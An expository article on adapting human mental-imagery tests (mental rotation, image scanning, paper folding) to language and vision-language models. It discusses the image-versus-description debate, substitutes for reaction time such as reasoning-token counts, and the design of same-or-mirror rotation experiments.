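# Behavioral tests for image-like representation in AI systems: mental rotation, image scanning, paper folding and grid transformation

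## What the tests are meant to detect

Psychologists devised behavioral tests for image-like representation to find out in what form people represent the things they imagine. In the classic versions, a person imagines rotating a figure, scanning a remembered map or folding a sheet of paper, and the experimenter records how long the person takes to answer and how often the answer is wrong. AI researchers now give adapted versions, along with puzzles about patterns on a grid, to text-only models and to models that also handle pictures. They want to find out whether these models solve the tasks using something like a picture or something like a written description.

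In one test item, participants imagine a capital D, turn it 90 degrees to the left, and attach a capital J beneath it, at the middle. The result looks like an umbrella. Finke, Pinker and Farah (1989), in *Reinterpreting Visual Patterns in Mental Imagery*, had the item read aloud to twelve students. Judging by their drawings afterwards, eleven assembled the figure correctly. Ten of those eleven named the umbrella, none of them before the J was added. McCarty and Morales (2025), in *Artificial Phantasia*, gave language models a reworded version as plain text.

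### The same umbrella in two formats

Representational format is the way a system encodes information, as distinct from what the information is about. The finished figure could sit in memory in at least two formats. An image-like format (the literature also calls it analog, depictive or pictorial) might hold it as a grid of filled and empty cells:

```
. . # # # . .
. # . . . # .
# . . . . . #
# # # # # # #
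. . . # . . .
. . . # . . .
. # . # . . .
. . # . . . .
```

A descriptive format, also called propositional, would hold it as facts in structured symbols:

```
edge E:    straight, horizontal, length 6
arc A:     joins the two ends of E, bulges upward
stroke S:  straight, vertical, length 3, top end at the midpoint of E
hook H:    joins the lower end of S, curves left and then up
```

Neither representation contains the word "umbrella", so a further process has to match the shape to a name. Both representations still contain the figure's geometry after assembly, which Finke and colleagues stressed is necessary for this matching.

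They differ in how they contain it. Kosslyn, Pinker and colleagues (1979), who set out one of the main theories of mental imagery, define depiction as representation in which any part stands for the corresponding part of the object. Deleting the top four rows of the grid, for example, leaves a picture of a handle. Their counterexample, which they owe to the philosopher Ned Block, is the phrase "my car", because "my" is part of the phrase but doesn't stand for any part of the car.

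The grid and the list also represent distance differently. In the grid, more cells lie between the hook and the top of the canopy than between the hook and the flat edge, matching the greater distance on the umbrella. In the list, "length 6" takes up no more room than "length 3". A grid must also specify size and orientation, because filling in the cells of a D requires settling how large it is and which way up it stands, whereas the list would still describe a shape without "horizontal" and both lengths.

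The cells of an image-like representation need not be physically next to each other. A computer may scatter an array across its memory, and Kosslyn, in a later book, still counted such an array as depictive because the processes that read it treat some points as near and others as far. Pylyshyn (2002), in *Mental imagery*, the best-known critique of this theory, objected that the nearness then lies in how people interpret the array. He argued that nothing in the array itself requires a process to pass through neighboring cells, so a theorist can give such a "functional" space any properties. The objection matters for AI models because their internal activity consists of long lists of numbers with no obvious layout. To call part of that activity image-like, a researcher has to show that the model's own computations treat some points in it as near and others as far.

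### Why a larger transformation should cost more

Nobody can look at a format directly through behavior, so the classic tests work from cost. On the theory of Kosslyn and colleagues, people transform a mental image in small steps, and the image passes through intermediate states on the way. Their computer simulation kept an image as dots in a matrix and rotated it by shifting the dots around a pivot. They gave practical reasons for small steps. The system can check after each one whether it has gone far enough, distortion probably grows with the size of a step, and a process that repeats one identical step is simple to control. The consequence is that a larger rotation needs more steps and takes longer. If everything apart from the rotation (looking at the figures, pressing the button) takes a fixed time *a*, and each degree adds a constant *b*, the response time is

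T(θ) = a + bθ

where θ is the angular disparity, the angle by which one figure must turn to line up with the other. Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler reported a straight line of this sort in 1971, for people judging whether two drawings showed the same three-dimensional shape. In image scanning the distance across the imagined map takes the place of θ, and in paper folding the number of folds does.

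A description can change by rule instead. Suppose that it lists the corner points of a figure as coordinates. Turning the figure through θ about the origin moves the point (x, y) to

x′ = x cos θ − y sin θ
y′ = x sin θ + y cos θ

which is four multiplications, one subtraction and one addition per point, at 10 degrees and at 170 alike. For such a system *b* is zero. The D in the umbrella item needs even less: "vertical" becomes "horizontal" for the straight edge, and the arc that bulged to the right now bulges upward.

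Neither prediction is strict, and Kosslyn and colleagues recognized one of the exceptions. Their simulation could also let an image fade and generate a new one at the new orientation. They called this a "blink" transformation, and its time should not depend on how far the figure turns. They thought that people usually prefer small steps because blinking takes more effort, and they reported early scanning results in which blinking was faster only beyond a certain distance. A system with good images could therefore show no slope. A descriptive system with little working memory, on the other hand, might recompute a figure's coordinates a few degrees at a time and so take longer for larger angles. A slope is evidence about format only when combined with an assumption about how the system carries out the transformation.

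The umbrella item has no slope to measure because it contains one rotation and the experimenter scores the name given at the end. Turning it into a test of the kind described here would require a series of items that differ in the size of a transformation and in as little else as possible.

### What Kosslyn and Pylyshyn claimed

Kosslyn claimed that people's mental images are temporary spatial displays in active memory, which the mind generates from more abstract information in long-term memory, much as a computer draws a picture on a screen from stored data. He and his co-authors called the images "quasi-pictorial" because they are not physical pictures. They also held that the displays contribute to thinking. The rival possibility was that images are a by-product, like lights on the outside of a computter that flash as it adds but play no part in the calculation. The theory allowed that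 some thought is not pictorial. Its simulation stored facts about objects in a propositional format alongside records of how they looked, and used both to build an image.

Pylyshyn defended the null hypothesis that reasoning with images involves the same form of representation and the same processes as reasoning in general. On this view, imagery is special only in its subject matter, which includes how things look. He attributed many of the classic results to tacit knowledge, which is what a subject already knows about how things look or move. When asked to imagine an event, he argued, people simulate what they would see if it happened in front of them, and their knowledge of the event determines the timing of the simulation. He explained mental rotation instead by the computational demands of the task and the limits of working memory. He admitted that he privately doubted the null hypothesis,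 but objected that nobody had yet specified how images differ from other thoughts.

Pylyshyn describes a box of unknown construction that emits long and short pulses, with certain sequences nearly always coming in a certain order. The pulses are English words in Morse code, and the pattern comes from the spelling rule that *i* comes before *e* except after *c*, not from the box's wiring. The same box would produce a different pattern if English were spelled differently. The same caution applies to language models, perhaps more than to people, because they learn from enormous quantities of human writing. A regularity in a model's answers about rotated objects may come from the way it encodes shapes, or from regularities in what people have written about rotated objects.

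### How models take in and produce text and pictures

A model's design does not settle the question of format before testing. A text-only language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through the many layers of a transformer, the standard network design. It then produces text one token at a time. In the umbrella item, such a model receives the letter D as a symbol rather than a shape, and whatever it has learned about how a D looks comes from text.

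A vision-language model takes images as well as text and answers in text. According to McCarty and Morales, developers usually train an image encoder, a network that converts pictures into vectors, and align it with an existing language model so that the picture vectors are in the same space as the word vectors. They then train the two together, often on mixed text and images. A model of this kind can also be given a text-only test, in which the items are presented as words or characters. Although it receives no images during such a test, its earlier training on images helped to shape it.

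Unified multimodal models also generate images. The survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) divides them into an encoder for each kind of input, a shared backbone that combines the inputs, and a decoder that turns the result into text or an image. The designs differ mostly in how they produce the image, and *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) sorts them that way. Chameleon and Emu3 produce an image as a sequence of tokens, as they do a sentence. Transfusion and BAGEL process text and images with one transformer but produce the image by diffusion, which starts from noise and removes it in stages. OmniGen2 and Qwen-Image pass the internal vectors of a vision-language model to a separate image generator. *Omni-Diffusion-Distill* (2026) describes another group that uses a form of diffusion for both text and images, filling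 in masked tokens from a shared vocabulary.

None of this establishes the format in which a model works on an imagined figure. A descriptive format looks most likely in text-only models, but verbal input does not guarantee one. McCarty and Morales treat success by a model with no image training as a sign of propositional reasoning, because no visual information ever entered it. But they also cite evidence that text-only models can develop internal representations that match a spatial layout from written accounts of moving through a space alone. Kosslyn and colleagues report a similar finding in people. Subjects built their images from verbal descriptions of a scene, and the time they took to scan between two objects still depended on the distance between them.

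A model that takes images as input does not necessarily represent them in an image-like format either. McCarty and Morales cite findings that the language part of a vision-language model converts pictorial information into a more linguistic form early in its processing. They therefore allow for a possibility between pure description and inner pictures, in which a model learns from images what an umbrella looks like but stores that knowledge as a description.

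A unified model that can draw may not reason with drawings. *DiFuse* (2026) reports that in most of these models, the representations used for understanding guide image generation, but the intermediate states of generation rarely feed back into understanding. Such a model could draw a good umbrella on request but not use its image-generation machinery when answering a question about one. The leading commercial systems are harder to assess because their developers tend not to disclose the architecture.

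### Three questions to keep apart

Results from these tests bear on three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the model can solve the task, whether its performance varies as expected of an image-like process, and whether it uses an image-like format.

Suppose that two models judge whether pairs of figures match, at angular disparities from 20 to 160 degrees, where guessing would be right half the time. One is right on 95% of pairs at every angle. The other falls from 90% at the smallest angle to 60% at the largest. The more accurate model plainly solves the task, and its performance is flat. The weaker one solves it only in part, yet its errors rise with the angle as a process of small steps would lead one to expect. So skill at the task and the predicted pattern can come apart. And neither model's format follows from its score. The flat performance could come from a rotation rule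 applied to coordinates or from something like Kosslyn's blink, and the falling one from images that degrade step by step or from training data in which large rotations are rare. (The psychologist John Anderson went further in 1978 and argued that behavioral data alone cannot decide between the two formats.)

These tests do not measure conscious experience. People with aphantasia, who report no mental images, do almost as well as others on many imagery tasks, according to the studies that McCarty and Morales review.

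Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions about format from success at these tasks. The older argument about people took success at an item like the umbrella as a sign of inner pictures, because it seemed that no description would let someone discover the new shape. McCarty and Morales conclude from a language model's success that language alone may be enough. Their evidence weakens the older argument, because it is now much harder to assume that only a system with inner pictures could name the umbrella. But it doesn't show whether the model uses something like the grid or something like the list, and a model that tracks where the J sits under the D might be using either one.

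## Choosing a measure when the model has no reaction time

Psychologists test people on items rotated by increasing angles and plot response time against the angle. Language models have no direct counterpart to response time.

The amount of arithmetic in one pass through a transformer's layers depends on the size of the network and the length of the input, not on the input's content. A question about a 10-degree turn and an equally long question about a 170-degree turn therefore take the same amount of computation, as do two pairs of drawings of the same size. A model that has to answer in the next token can't spend longer on the harder problem, whatever format its internal representation takes.

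A researcher can still time the delay before a model answers, but that delay depends on the provider's machines and how busy they are. For this reason, the neuroscientist Andrea de Varda counted tokens instead of seconds when he compared models with people, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*. *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models* reports delays on multiple-choice questions about oral surgery. GPT-4o had a median delay of 0.2 seconds whether it was right or wrong. The reasoning model o3, which writes out intermediate text before it answers, took 2.0 seconds on questions it got right and 2.5 on those it got wrong. Its delays presumably differed because it wrote more on some questions than on others, and a researcher can count that text directly.

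### The slope in people

In the linear model, T(θ) = a + bθ, the slope *b* carries the evidence. Suppose that people rotate an image at 60 degrees per second, which is close to the rate Shepard and Metzler found. Then *b* is 1/60 of a second per degree, and a pair 120 degrees apart costs

T(120) − T(0) = 120 × 1/60 = 2 seconds

more than an aligned pair. The fixed time *a* cancels out. If looking at the figures and pressing the button takes one second, the two response times are one second and three seconds, and a person with slower hands has the same two-second difference.

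People's response times rise linearly with rotation angle only on average. *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (2025) reports this trend but also wide variation at every angle, including some fast answers at large angles that fit poorly with a fixed, continuous process. Variation between a model's trials is therefore not evidence that the model differs from people.

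### Accuracy and decision margin

The easiest substitute for reaction time is accuracy. The researcher presents many items at each angle and plots the percentage correct. The theory of small steps is about how long rotation takes, so it predicts more errors at larger angles only if we assume that each step also adds some distortion.

A model's accuracy can rise or stay flat as the angle grows. In *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), models answered questions from the viewpoint of a figure turned to various angles. On questions about what the figure could see, GPT-4o-mini scored 40% when the viewpoints were within 45 degrees of each other and 75% when they were nearly opposite. Another model scored between 75% and 79% at every angle. GPT-4o-mini's 40% is below chance, which an average over all angles would have hidden. It suggests that the model was applying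 a rule that works for opposite viewpoints but fails for aligned ones.

Small samples can produce or conceal a slope. If a model gets 75% right on 100 trials, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 100), or about 4.3 percentage points, and the 95% interval extends about 8.5 points either side. If the same model scores 65% on 100 trials at a larger angle, the 10-point drop has an interval of nearly 13 points either side, so it could easily be noise. Narrowing the interval around a single score to 3 points either side takes about 800 trials. Those trials should also use different items, because running one pair of figures 800 times shows how consistently the model treats that pair but little about the effect of angle.

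Accuracy is also a poor measure of the effect of angle when a model is nearly always right or guesses on every item, because it will barely change with angle in either case. Between those extremes, the same effect can look larger or smaller depending on the model's starting accuracy. Researchers often fit accuracy with logistic regression, which works in log odds. A drop of 0.5 in log odds lowers accuracy from 75% to about 65%, but from 98% only to about 97%. Two models could therefore lose the same amount per degree in log odds and look quite different on a plot of percentages.

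The decision margin can reveal a slope that accuracy hides. Before a model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The margin is the difference between the log probabilities of the right answer and the wrong one:

m = log p(right) − log p(wrong)

Suppose a hypothetical model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 at 20 degrees and 0.6 at 160 degrees, and the remaining probability to the wrong answer. If it always picks the more likely answer, it is right every time at both angles. But its margin, the natural log of the ratio of the two probabilities, falls from 2.2 to 0.4.

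There is some evidence that margins relate to human response times. Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, describes earlier work on logic problems in which language models had larger margins on the items that people answered faster. Binz and colleagues, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, fitted nearly four million human response times using a related quantity, the entropy of the model's answer distribution, which is high when several answers are about equally likely. The fit accounted for 87% of the variance with entropies from Centaur, a language model trained further on human choices, and 75% with entropies from the Llama model it was built on. Both figures include variance that the statistical model assigns to other sources, such as differences between participants, so the gap between them is more informative than either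 figure alone.

To use margins, the researcher needs access to the model's probabilities, which developers of commercial models often withhold. A model may also favor the word "same" because it is common, which shifts the margin on every item. Swapping the answer labels across trials exposes that bias. In a reasoning model, the margin at the final answer is nearly useless, because by then the model has usually written its conclusion and is only copying it. A smaller margin at larger angles may mean only that one pass of fixed length separates those pairs less well, not that the model took more steps.

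### Reasoning tokens

Reasoning tokens come closer to a duration because a model generates them one at a time and can generate more on a harder item. With an open model, the researcher counts the tokens between the markers that open and close the reasoning. Commercial developers may show only a summary of the reasoning, but a token count is often still available. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, notes that OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output.

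The linear model can also be used with tokens instead of seconds. The token counts below are invented, and each represents an average over many items and runs.

| Angular disparity | Mean reasoning tokens (invented) | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 420 | 400 |
| 40° | 440 | 460 |
| 80° | 515 | 520 |
| 120° | 570 | 580 |
| 160° | 655 | 640 |

To fit the line by least squares, we multiply each angle's deviation from the mean angle of 80 degrees by its token count, then divide the sum of these products by the sum of the squared deviations. The slope is 24,000 / 16,000 = 1.5 tokens per degree. The mean count is 520, so the intercept is 520 − 1.5 × 80 = 400. On this line, a 120-degree pair takes 180 more tokens than an aligned pair. With only five points, the 95% interval for the slope is about 1.0 to 2.0.

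The 180 tokens don't convert into the two seconds that people need. Only the shape of the two lines is comparable, and verbosity can change even that. If a new prompt makes the model twice as wordy, the line goes from 400 + 1.5θ to 800 + 3θ. The slope doubles even though the rotation is the same, while the ratio of slope to intercept stays constant. If the model instead starts every answer with a 200-token restatement of the question, the line becomes 600 + 1.5θ, so the ratio changes but the slope doesn't. Reporting both the slope and the ratio, and keeping the prompt identical across angles, is safest.

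Measuring effort by token count also requires that the model do its reasoning in the text it writes. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) cites findings that meaningless filler tokens can replace written reasoning on some tasks, and that models can be trained to reason without writing words. A model could therefore do much of a rotation inside its layers and write only a line or two about it. Its token count could then stay flat from one rotation to the next even if the amount of internal computation varied.

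In a rotation test, a model that works out coordinates in writing will find some angles easier than others because the arithmetic is simpler. The sine and cosine are 0, 1 or −1 at 90 and 180 degrees, but awkward decimals at 37 degrees. The model's token count would then dip at 90 and 180 degrees instead of rising steadily with the angle, and such dips would be good evidence of a written calculation. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025) argues that linguistic reasoning can't effectively substitute for mental rotation because continuous transformations are hard to express in discrete tokens. That seems too strong when a model receives a figure as coordinates, but it is more plausible when the model receives a drawing and has to locate the corners first.

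### Reasoning budgets

Researchers can also limit how much a model reasons and compare how far accuracy falls on different items. If larger rotations take more steps, a tight limit should reduce accuracy more at 160 degrees than at 20. If the model instead calculates coordinates in writing, using about the same number of steps at every angle, accuracy should fall about equally at all angles. The measure is how much more accuracy falls at large angles than at small ones. It is informative only if accuracy at small angles is below 100% without the limit, since a loss might not show otherwise.

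Most developers provide a setting for how much a model reasons. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI's models take an effort level from none to max, and Google's Gemini takes a thinking level. On the open model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, increasing the effort from 25 to 100 raised the average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and multiplied the number of output tokens by about 2.5.

The effort setting doesn't always have such a large effect. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) ran OpenAI's open models GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high effort, and the token counts barely changed on arithmetic. They concluded that the setting caps the length of the reasoning, while habits learned in training determine how much the model writes. If token counts barely change on a rotation test, a finding that budget has no effect reveals nothing about rotation, so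 experimenters should check the counts before looking at accuracy. The items must also be hard enough for more effort to help. Arthur found that it improved accuracy on the hardest third of his problems.

### The layer at which the answer becomes readable

The total computation in a forward pass is fixed, but the answer may be ready at an earlier layer for some items than for others. If a network rotated a figure by 10 degrees in each layer, it would finish a 10-degree item after one layer and a 170-degree item after seventeen, though both would still pass through the remaining layers.

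To look for this, the researcher records the activity after each layer and tries to read the answer from it. One way is to apply the model's final step, which turns activity into scores for words, to the earlier layers. Another is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the answer from the activity. The measure is the first layer at which the right answer ranks first and stays first in later layers. Arthur points to a related measure, which counts how often deep layers revise the token the model is about to produce.

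Measuring the layer at which an answer becomes readable requires access to the model's internal activity. It also treats depth as a kind of time, which is reasonable insofar as each layer works on the output of the one before. But the scale is coarse, with a few dozen layers in many models, and it gives no value for an answer that never becomes readable. The reading method can also place the answer too late or too early. The model's final step may decode early layers poorly and miss an answer that is already present, while a powerful probe may work out the answer itself from information the model hasn't yet combined.

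### Token counts and human response times

Of the five substitutes, researchers have compared reasoning tokens with human response times most directly. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, gave people and reasoning models the same problems in seven tasks: arithmetic in numerals, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, formal logic, relational reasoning, intuitive reasoning, and the ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers how one colored grid becomes another and applies the change to a new grid. Their main model was DeepSeek-R1. Within tasks, Davidson reports, its token counts correlated with average human response times at between 0.34 and 0.89. (Arthur quotes a lower figure, 0.27, for relational reasoning.)

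Hu and Wang report a mean correlation of 0.57 within tasks and a correlation of 0.97 across tasks. The second figure is less impressive than it looks because it is based on only seven points, one for each task, and mostly reflects the fact that arithmetic is quick and ARC puzzles are slow for both people and models. A rotation test is more like the within-task comparison, since its items share a format and differ in difficulty.

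Item length alone can make people's response times correlate with models' token counts, because a longer problem takes people longer to read and may give a model more to repeat. In Arthur's study, 120 people and seven reasoning models chose between two explanations for what happened in the middle of a short story. There were 160 stories, and each person saw 40. Response time correlated with item length at 0.67. If token counts correlated with length at 0.6, response times and token counts would correlate at 0.6 × 0.67, or about 0.4, just because both correlate with length. Arthur therefore predicted response times and token counts from length, subtracted the predictions, and correlated what was left. The remaining correlations ranged from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-120B.

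It is unclear how much of that is specific to reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary language model told to think step by step, reached 0.20, which was not reliably different from DeepSeek-R1's 0.33. Noise in the token counts also affects the correlation. When Arthur averaged 25 runs of GPT-OSS-20B at the recommended sampling setting, instead of using a single run that always chose the most likely token, the correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55. Using a single run per item would probably obscure a rotation slope in the same way.

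Averaging over items can make human response times and model token counts seem to agree far more closely. Davidson had 1,854 people and six models choose which of two invented social media posts more clearly broke a hate speech policy. He made the choice harder by giving both posts the same slur, which removed the obvious cue. People then took 31% longer, and the models wrote 51% to 306% more tokens. For individual decisions, time and tokens correlated at only 0.15 to 0.19. When he averaged over all pairs with the same combination of slurs, the correlations were 0.85 to 0.93. In a rotation study, averages at five angles could likewise correlate very strongly even if individual responses vary mostly for reasons other than angle.

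Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, objected to de Varda and colleagues' conclusions. They varied the length of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, removing it entirely in one condition, and accuracy barely changed in five of six tasks. The model also wrote about as much for sums with one-digit numbers as for those with two-digit numbers, which took people longer. Vankov and colleagues suggested that models were reproducing a pattern learned from training examples, in which harder problems come with longer solutions.

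Hu and Wang's results count against the simplest version of this. They compared easier and harder arithmetic problems, such as those with and without carrying, and the harder problems took more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons. Some of the differences were small, and a model could have learned even these from worked solutions. Still, token length responds to fairly fine differences in difficulty, at least in arithmetic.

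A correlation between people's response times and a model's token counts does not show that they solve the problems in the same way. In a rotation test, figures with more corners might take people longer because they have more to hold in a mental image, and take a model longer because it has more coordinates to write down. Seconds and tokens would then be highly correlated even though the model used no image. In replies that Hu and Wang summarize, De Varda and colleagues defend the correlation as a fact about how effort is distributed and leave open which procedures produce it.

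In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Han-yu Wang (2026) found a difference of this kind on the ARC puzzles in the same data. Models tended to reason longer on puzzles that took people longer, though the correlations were only 0.16 to 0.30. Wang then compared successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle. People's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failures, perhaps because many people gave up early. The models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones, and at equal length they contained more phrases such as "wait" and "actually". The data included only one attempt per model on each puzzle, so this compares different models on the same puzzle, not repeated attempts by one model. In a rotation test, failures become more common as the angle grows, so they may account for part of a rise in token count. Fitting the slope separately to correct answers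 would help show how much of the rise comes from failures.

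## Running a mental rotation test with pictures

A mental rotation test asks whether two pictures show the same object at different angles or two objects that are mirror images of each other. Most versions for AI models derive from an experiment on eight adults, reported in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects* (Shepard and Metzler, 1971).

### The 1971 experiment

Each object consisted of ten cubes joined face to face in a chain with three right-angled bends. Shepard and Metzler used five such objects and their five mirror images. A computer drew every object from 18 viewpoints, 20 degrees apart around a vertical axis. Shepard and Metzler kept seven views of each object and left out any in which one part completely hid another.

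Each person judged 1,600 pairs of drawings over eight to ten sessions, pulling a right-hand lever if the two objects had the same shape and a left-hand lever if they did not. Half of the pairs showed the same object in two orientations, which differed by 0 to 180 degrees in steps of 20. The other half showed an object and its mirror image, usually also rotated. A mirror image has the same number of cubes and the same bends, so nobody could answer by spotting a feature that only one object had. Shepard and Metzler made the shapes unfamiliar for the same reason.

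In half of the "same" pairs, one drawing was a copy of the other turned on the page (a rotation in the picture plane). In the rest, the object had turned about the vertical axis (a rotation in depth), so some edges in the drawing get shorter and some faces come into view or disappear.

Response times rose in a straight line with angle for both kinds of rotation. People took about one second when the objects were already aligned and between four and six seconds at 180 degrees, depending on the person. Shepard and Metzler fitted a curve to each person's times for each kind of rotation, and all 16 curves showed a strong linear trend and no reliable bend. The slowest people, who took about five seconds longer at 180 degrees than at zero, would have been turning the objects at about 36 degrees per second, well below the average of roughly 60. Only 3.2% of answers were wrong, so angle mainly affected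 response time.

Rotation in depth took no longer than rotation on the page. If people had been mentally rotating the flat drawings, they should have failed on the depth pairs, because no rotation of one drawing on the page produces the other. They reported seeing the drawings as solid objects that they could imagine turning about either axis with equal ease. The "different" pairs have no slope of response time against angle, because no rotation aligns an object with its mirror image. People took an average of 3.8 seconds on these pairs, nearly a second longer than on the "same" pairs.

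According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Mental Imagery*, mental rotation findings seemed to refute the behaviorist doctrine that thought depends entirely on language, because they suggested that analog representations are important in thinking. But the neural network in *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* compares symbolic descriptions of two cube figures, and it also tends to need more steps when the angle between them is larger. Views that are far apart are more likely to yield different descriptions, and the network then has to make one or more discrete turns before the descriptions match. The model partly explains people's response times.

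### Building a version for a model

An experimenter who adapts the test for a vision-language model should start by generating new objects. The 1971 drawings appear in many textbooks and web pages, so they are probably in the model's training data. Familiar objects can also make rotation unnecessary. *Re-assessing the evidence for mental rotation abilities in children using computational models* (2025) describes a simple program that recognizes whether a change in an object's appearance is a true rotation. The program succeeded with common objects at nearly every angle, but it failed at angles above 10 degrees when the objects were cube figures like Shepard and Metzler's and the wrong outcomes were mirror images.

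Each object must differ from its mirror image, which a short program can check. The program stores the figure as a list of cube coordinates, reverses the sign of every x-coordinate to make the mirror image, and compares this with the original in each of the 24 orientations possible on a grid. If any of them match, both answers are correct and the object can't be used in the test. The program should also compare the original with itself in the other 23 orientations. A figure that looks the same after half a turn has no single angular disparity, because turning it 160 degrees one way looks the same as turning it 20 degrees the other way.

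Most capital letters are too symmetric for a mental rotation test. In a plain typeface, 16 of the 26 (A, B, C, D, E, H, I, K, M, O, T, U, V, W, X and Y) can be rotated to match their mirror images, and N, S and Z look the same after half a turn.

Using mirror images as the wrong answers prevents a model from passing by spotting a distinctive feature, as it did for people. Not every test called "mental rotation" uses mirror images. *Spatial-IQ* (Rim, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a task in which a model looks at a stack of objects and counts those that would disappear from view after a turn of 90 or 180 degrees. A model could do this by reasoning about which objects are behind which, so its score isn't comparable with a score on a same-or-mirror test.

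Angles should be evenly spaced from 0 to 180 degrees, with as many clockwise turns as counterclockwise ones. Suppose an experimenter has 100 objects and uses the ten angles of the 1971 experiment. If each object appears at every angle in a "same" pair and a mirror pair, on the page and in depth, and in both left-right orders, that makes 100 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 800 trials per angle and 8,000 in total. The accuracy measured at each angle would be uncertain by about 3 percentage points either way, or somewhat more because each object appears in eight trials per angle. Rotations in depth double the number of trials, but they are worth keeping because a model that compares pictures as flat patterns should do worse on them than on rotations on the page, whereas people did not. The experimenter should also draw each picture afresh at its angle, because turning a finished image blurs its edges at 40 degrees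 but not at 90 or 180.

Before attempting any rotation, the model should show that it can tell an object from its mirror image when both are the same way up. Two identical copies would be too easy to match, so one picture in each pair should differ slightly in size or shading. Models may lack this kind of perception, which psychologists can take for granted in adults. *RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of images whose orientation people identify easily but GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro got wrong. In the pilot for *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, models struggled to tell which way a person seen from above was facing, so the experimenters had to add an arrow.

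Finally, "same" and "mirror" should each be correct on half of the trials at every angle, and the labels for the two answers should swap places across trials. The experimenter should plot accuracy for the two kinds of pair separately as well as together. A model that can't tell an object from its mirror image, but tends to answer "same" when two pictures look roughly alike, might answer "same" to 90% of all pairs at 20 degrees and 50% at 160 degrees. Its accuracy on "same" pairs would then fall from 90% to 50%, much as it would if the model rotated the object in small, error-prone steps. Its accuracy on mirror pairs would rise from 10% to 50%. The average would be 50% at every angle, correctly showing that the model can't tell the two kinds of pair apart.

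### Letters at 36 angles

The closest equivalent to Shepard and Metzler's curve for vision-language models is in *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, by Budny, Ghods and colleagues. They used 26 letters at 36 orientations, 10 degrees apart. Each letter at each orientation appeared in four kinds of pair, in which the two letters were either the same or mirror images and the first was either normal or reversed. This gave 36 × 4 × 26 = 3,744 trials. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen2.5 VL took the full set. People recruited online each answered 50 trials drawn from a fifth of the set.

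People took longer and made somewhat more errors as the angle grew. The models' accuracy fell much more steeply, with the sharpest drops beyond 75 degrees. Across angles up to 90 degrees, average human response time and model accuracy correlated at −0.88. People were right on 79.6% of all trials and the models on 56.7%, where guessing would give 50%. Asking the models to reason in writing raised their accuracy only to 56.9%. The reasoning models o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 did little better, at 58.1%.

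Budny and colleagues then tested o3 in ChatGPT, where it could crop and rotate images, on 100 harder trials with angles from 90 to 270 degrees. It got 88.8% right (95% interval 81.0% to 93.6%), compared with 75.2% for people and 48.4% for the reasoning models without tools. Budny and colleagues call o3's result near-perfect, which overstates it.

Budny and colleagues conclude that the models cannot process visual material serially. The models can work in steps only by writing text, which the researchers consider a poor medium for rotation. The models succeed when a tool supplies the missing steps.

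### Other explanations for the curve

The correlation adds little to this argument. It has only ten data points, one for each angle from 0 to 90 degrees, so its 95% interval runs from about −0.56 to −0.97. Any steady fall in accuracy with angle would also have produced a strong correlation. Beyond 90 degrees, the models' accuracy is already near chance. Without written reasoning, they scored 47.8% on the harder trials, which is indistinguishable from guessing. We therefore can't tell whether a turn of 160 degrees is harder for them than a turn of 100, as it is for people.

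A more serious problem is that models learn mostly from upright letters. Suppose a model can tell an R from a reversed R when the letter is within about 75 degrees of upright, and guesses otherwise. Its accuracy would drop sharply at about the angle that Budny and colleagues found, even though the model never mentally rotated the letter.

The simplest small-step account fits the late drop less well. If every degree of rotation carried the same small risk of losing the figure, accuracy would fall fastest at small angles and then level off towards 50%. A small-step account could explain a late drop only if errors built up without affecting accuracy until they passed some threshold, which is possible but is an extra assumption.

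The result with the tool fits both explanations, because rotating the picture removes the angular disparity and can also put the letter upright. It suggests that o3 can tell a letter from its mirror image once the two are aligned, at least if it judged the rotated pictures by looking at them rather than comparing their pixels in code.

The choice of letters may also have lowered the scores. Budny and colleagues call their stimuli both letters and "character-like shapes", and they don't explain how they handled symmetrical ones. With a full set of plain capitals, a perfect observer would score only about 69%, because "same" and "mirror" pairs look alike for 16 of the 26 letters. People scored higher, so the test can't have used that set, but a lower-case *o* or *x* has the same problem. Symmetrical letters would pull accuracy towards 50% at every angle, so they could not have created the slope.

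To separate the effect of angular disparity from that of familiarity with upright letters, an experimenter has to vary the two independently. The 3,744 trials include only one angle per pair. If the reference letter was always upright, the disparity always equaled the tilt of the other letter, and no analysis could tell their effects apart. The experimenter can avoid this by tilting both letters, one to *m* − δ/2 and the other to *m* + δ/2, where δ is the disparity and *m* is the average tilt.

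| Tilt of the two letters | Angular disparity | Average tilt from upright |
|---|---|---|
| 0° and 20° | 20° | 10° |
| 0° and 160° | 160° | 80° |
| 80° and 100° | 20° | 90° |
| 10° and 170° | 160° | 90° |

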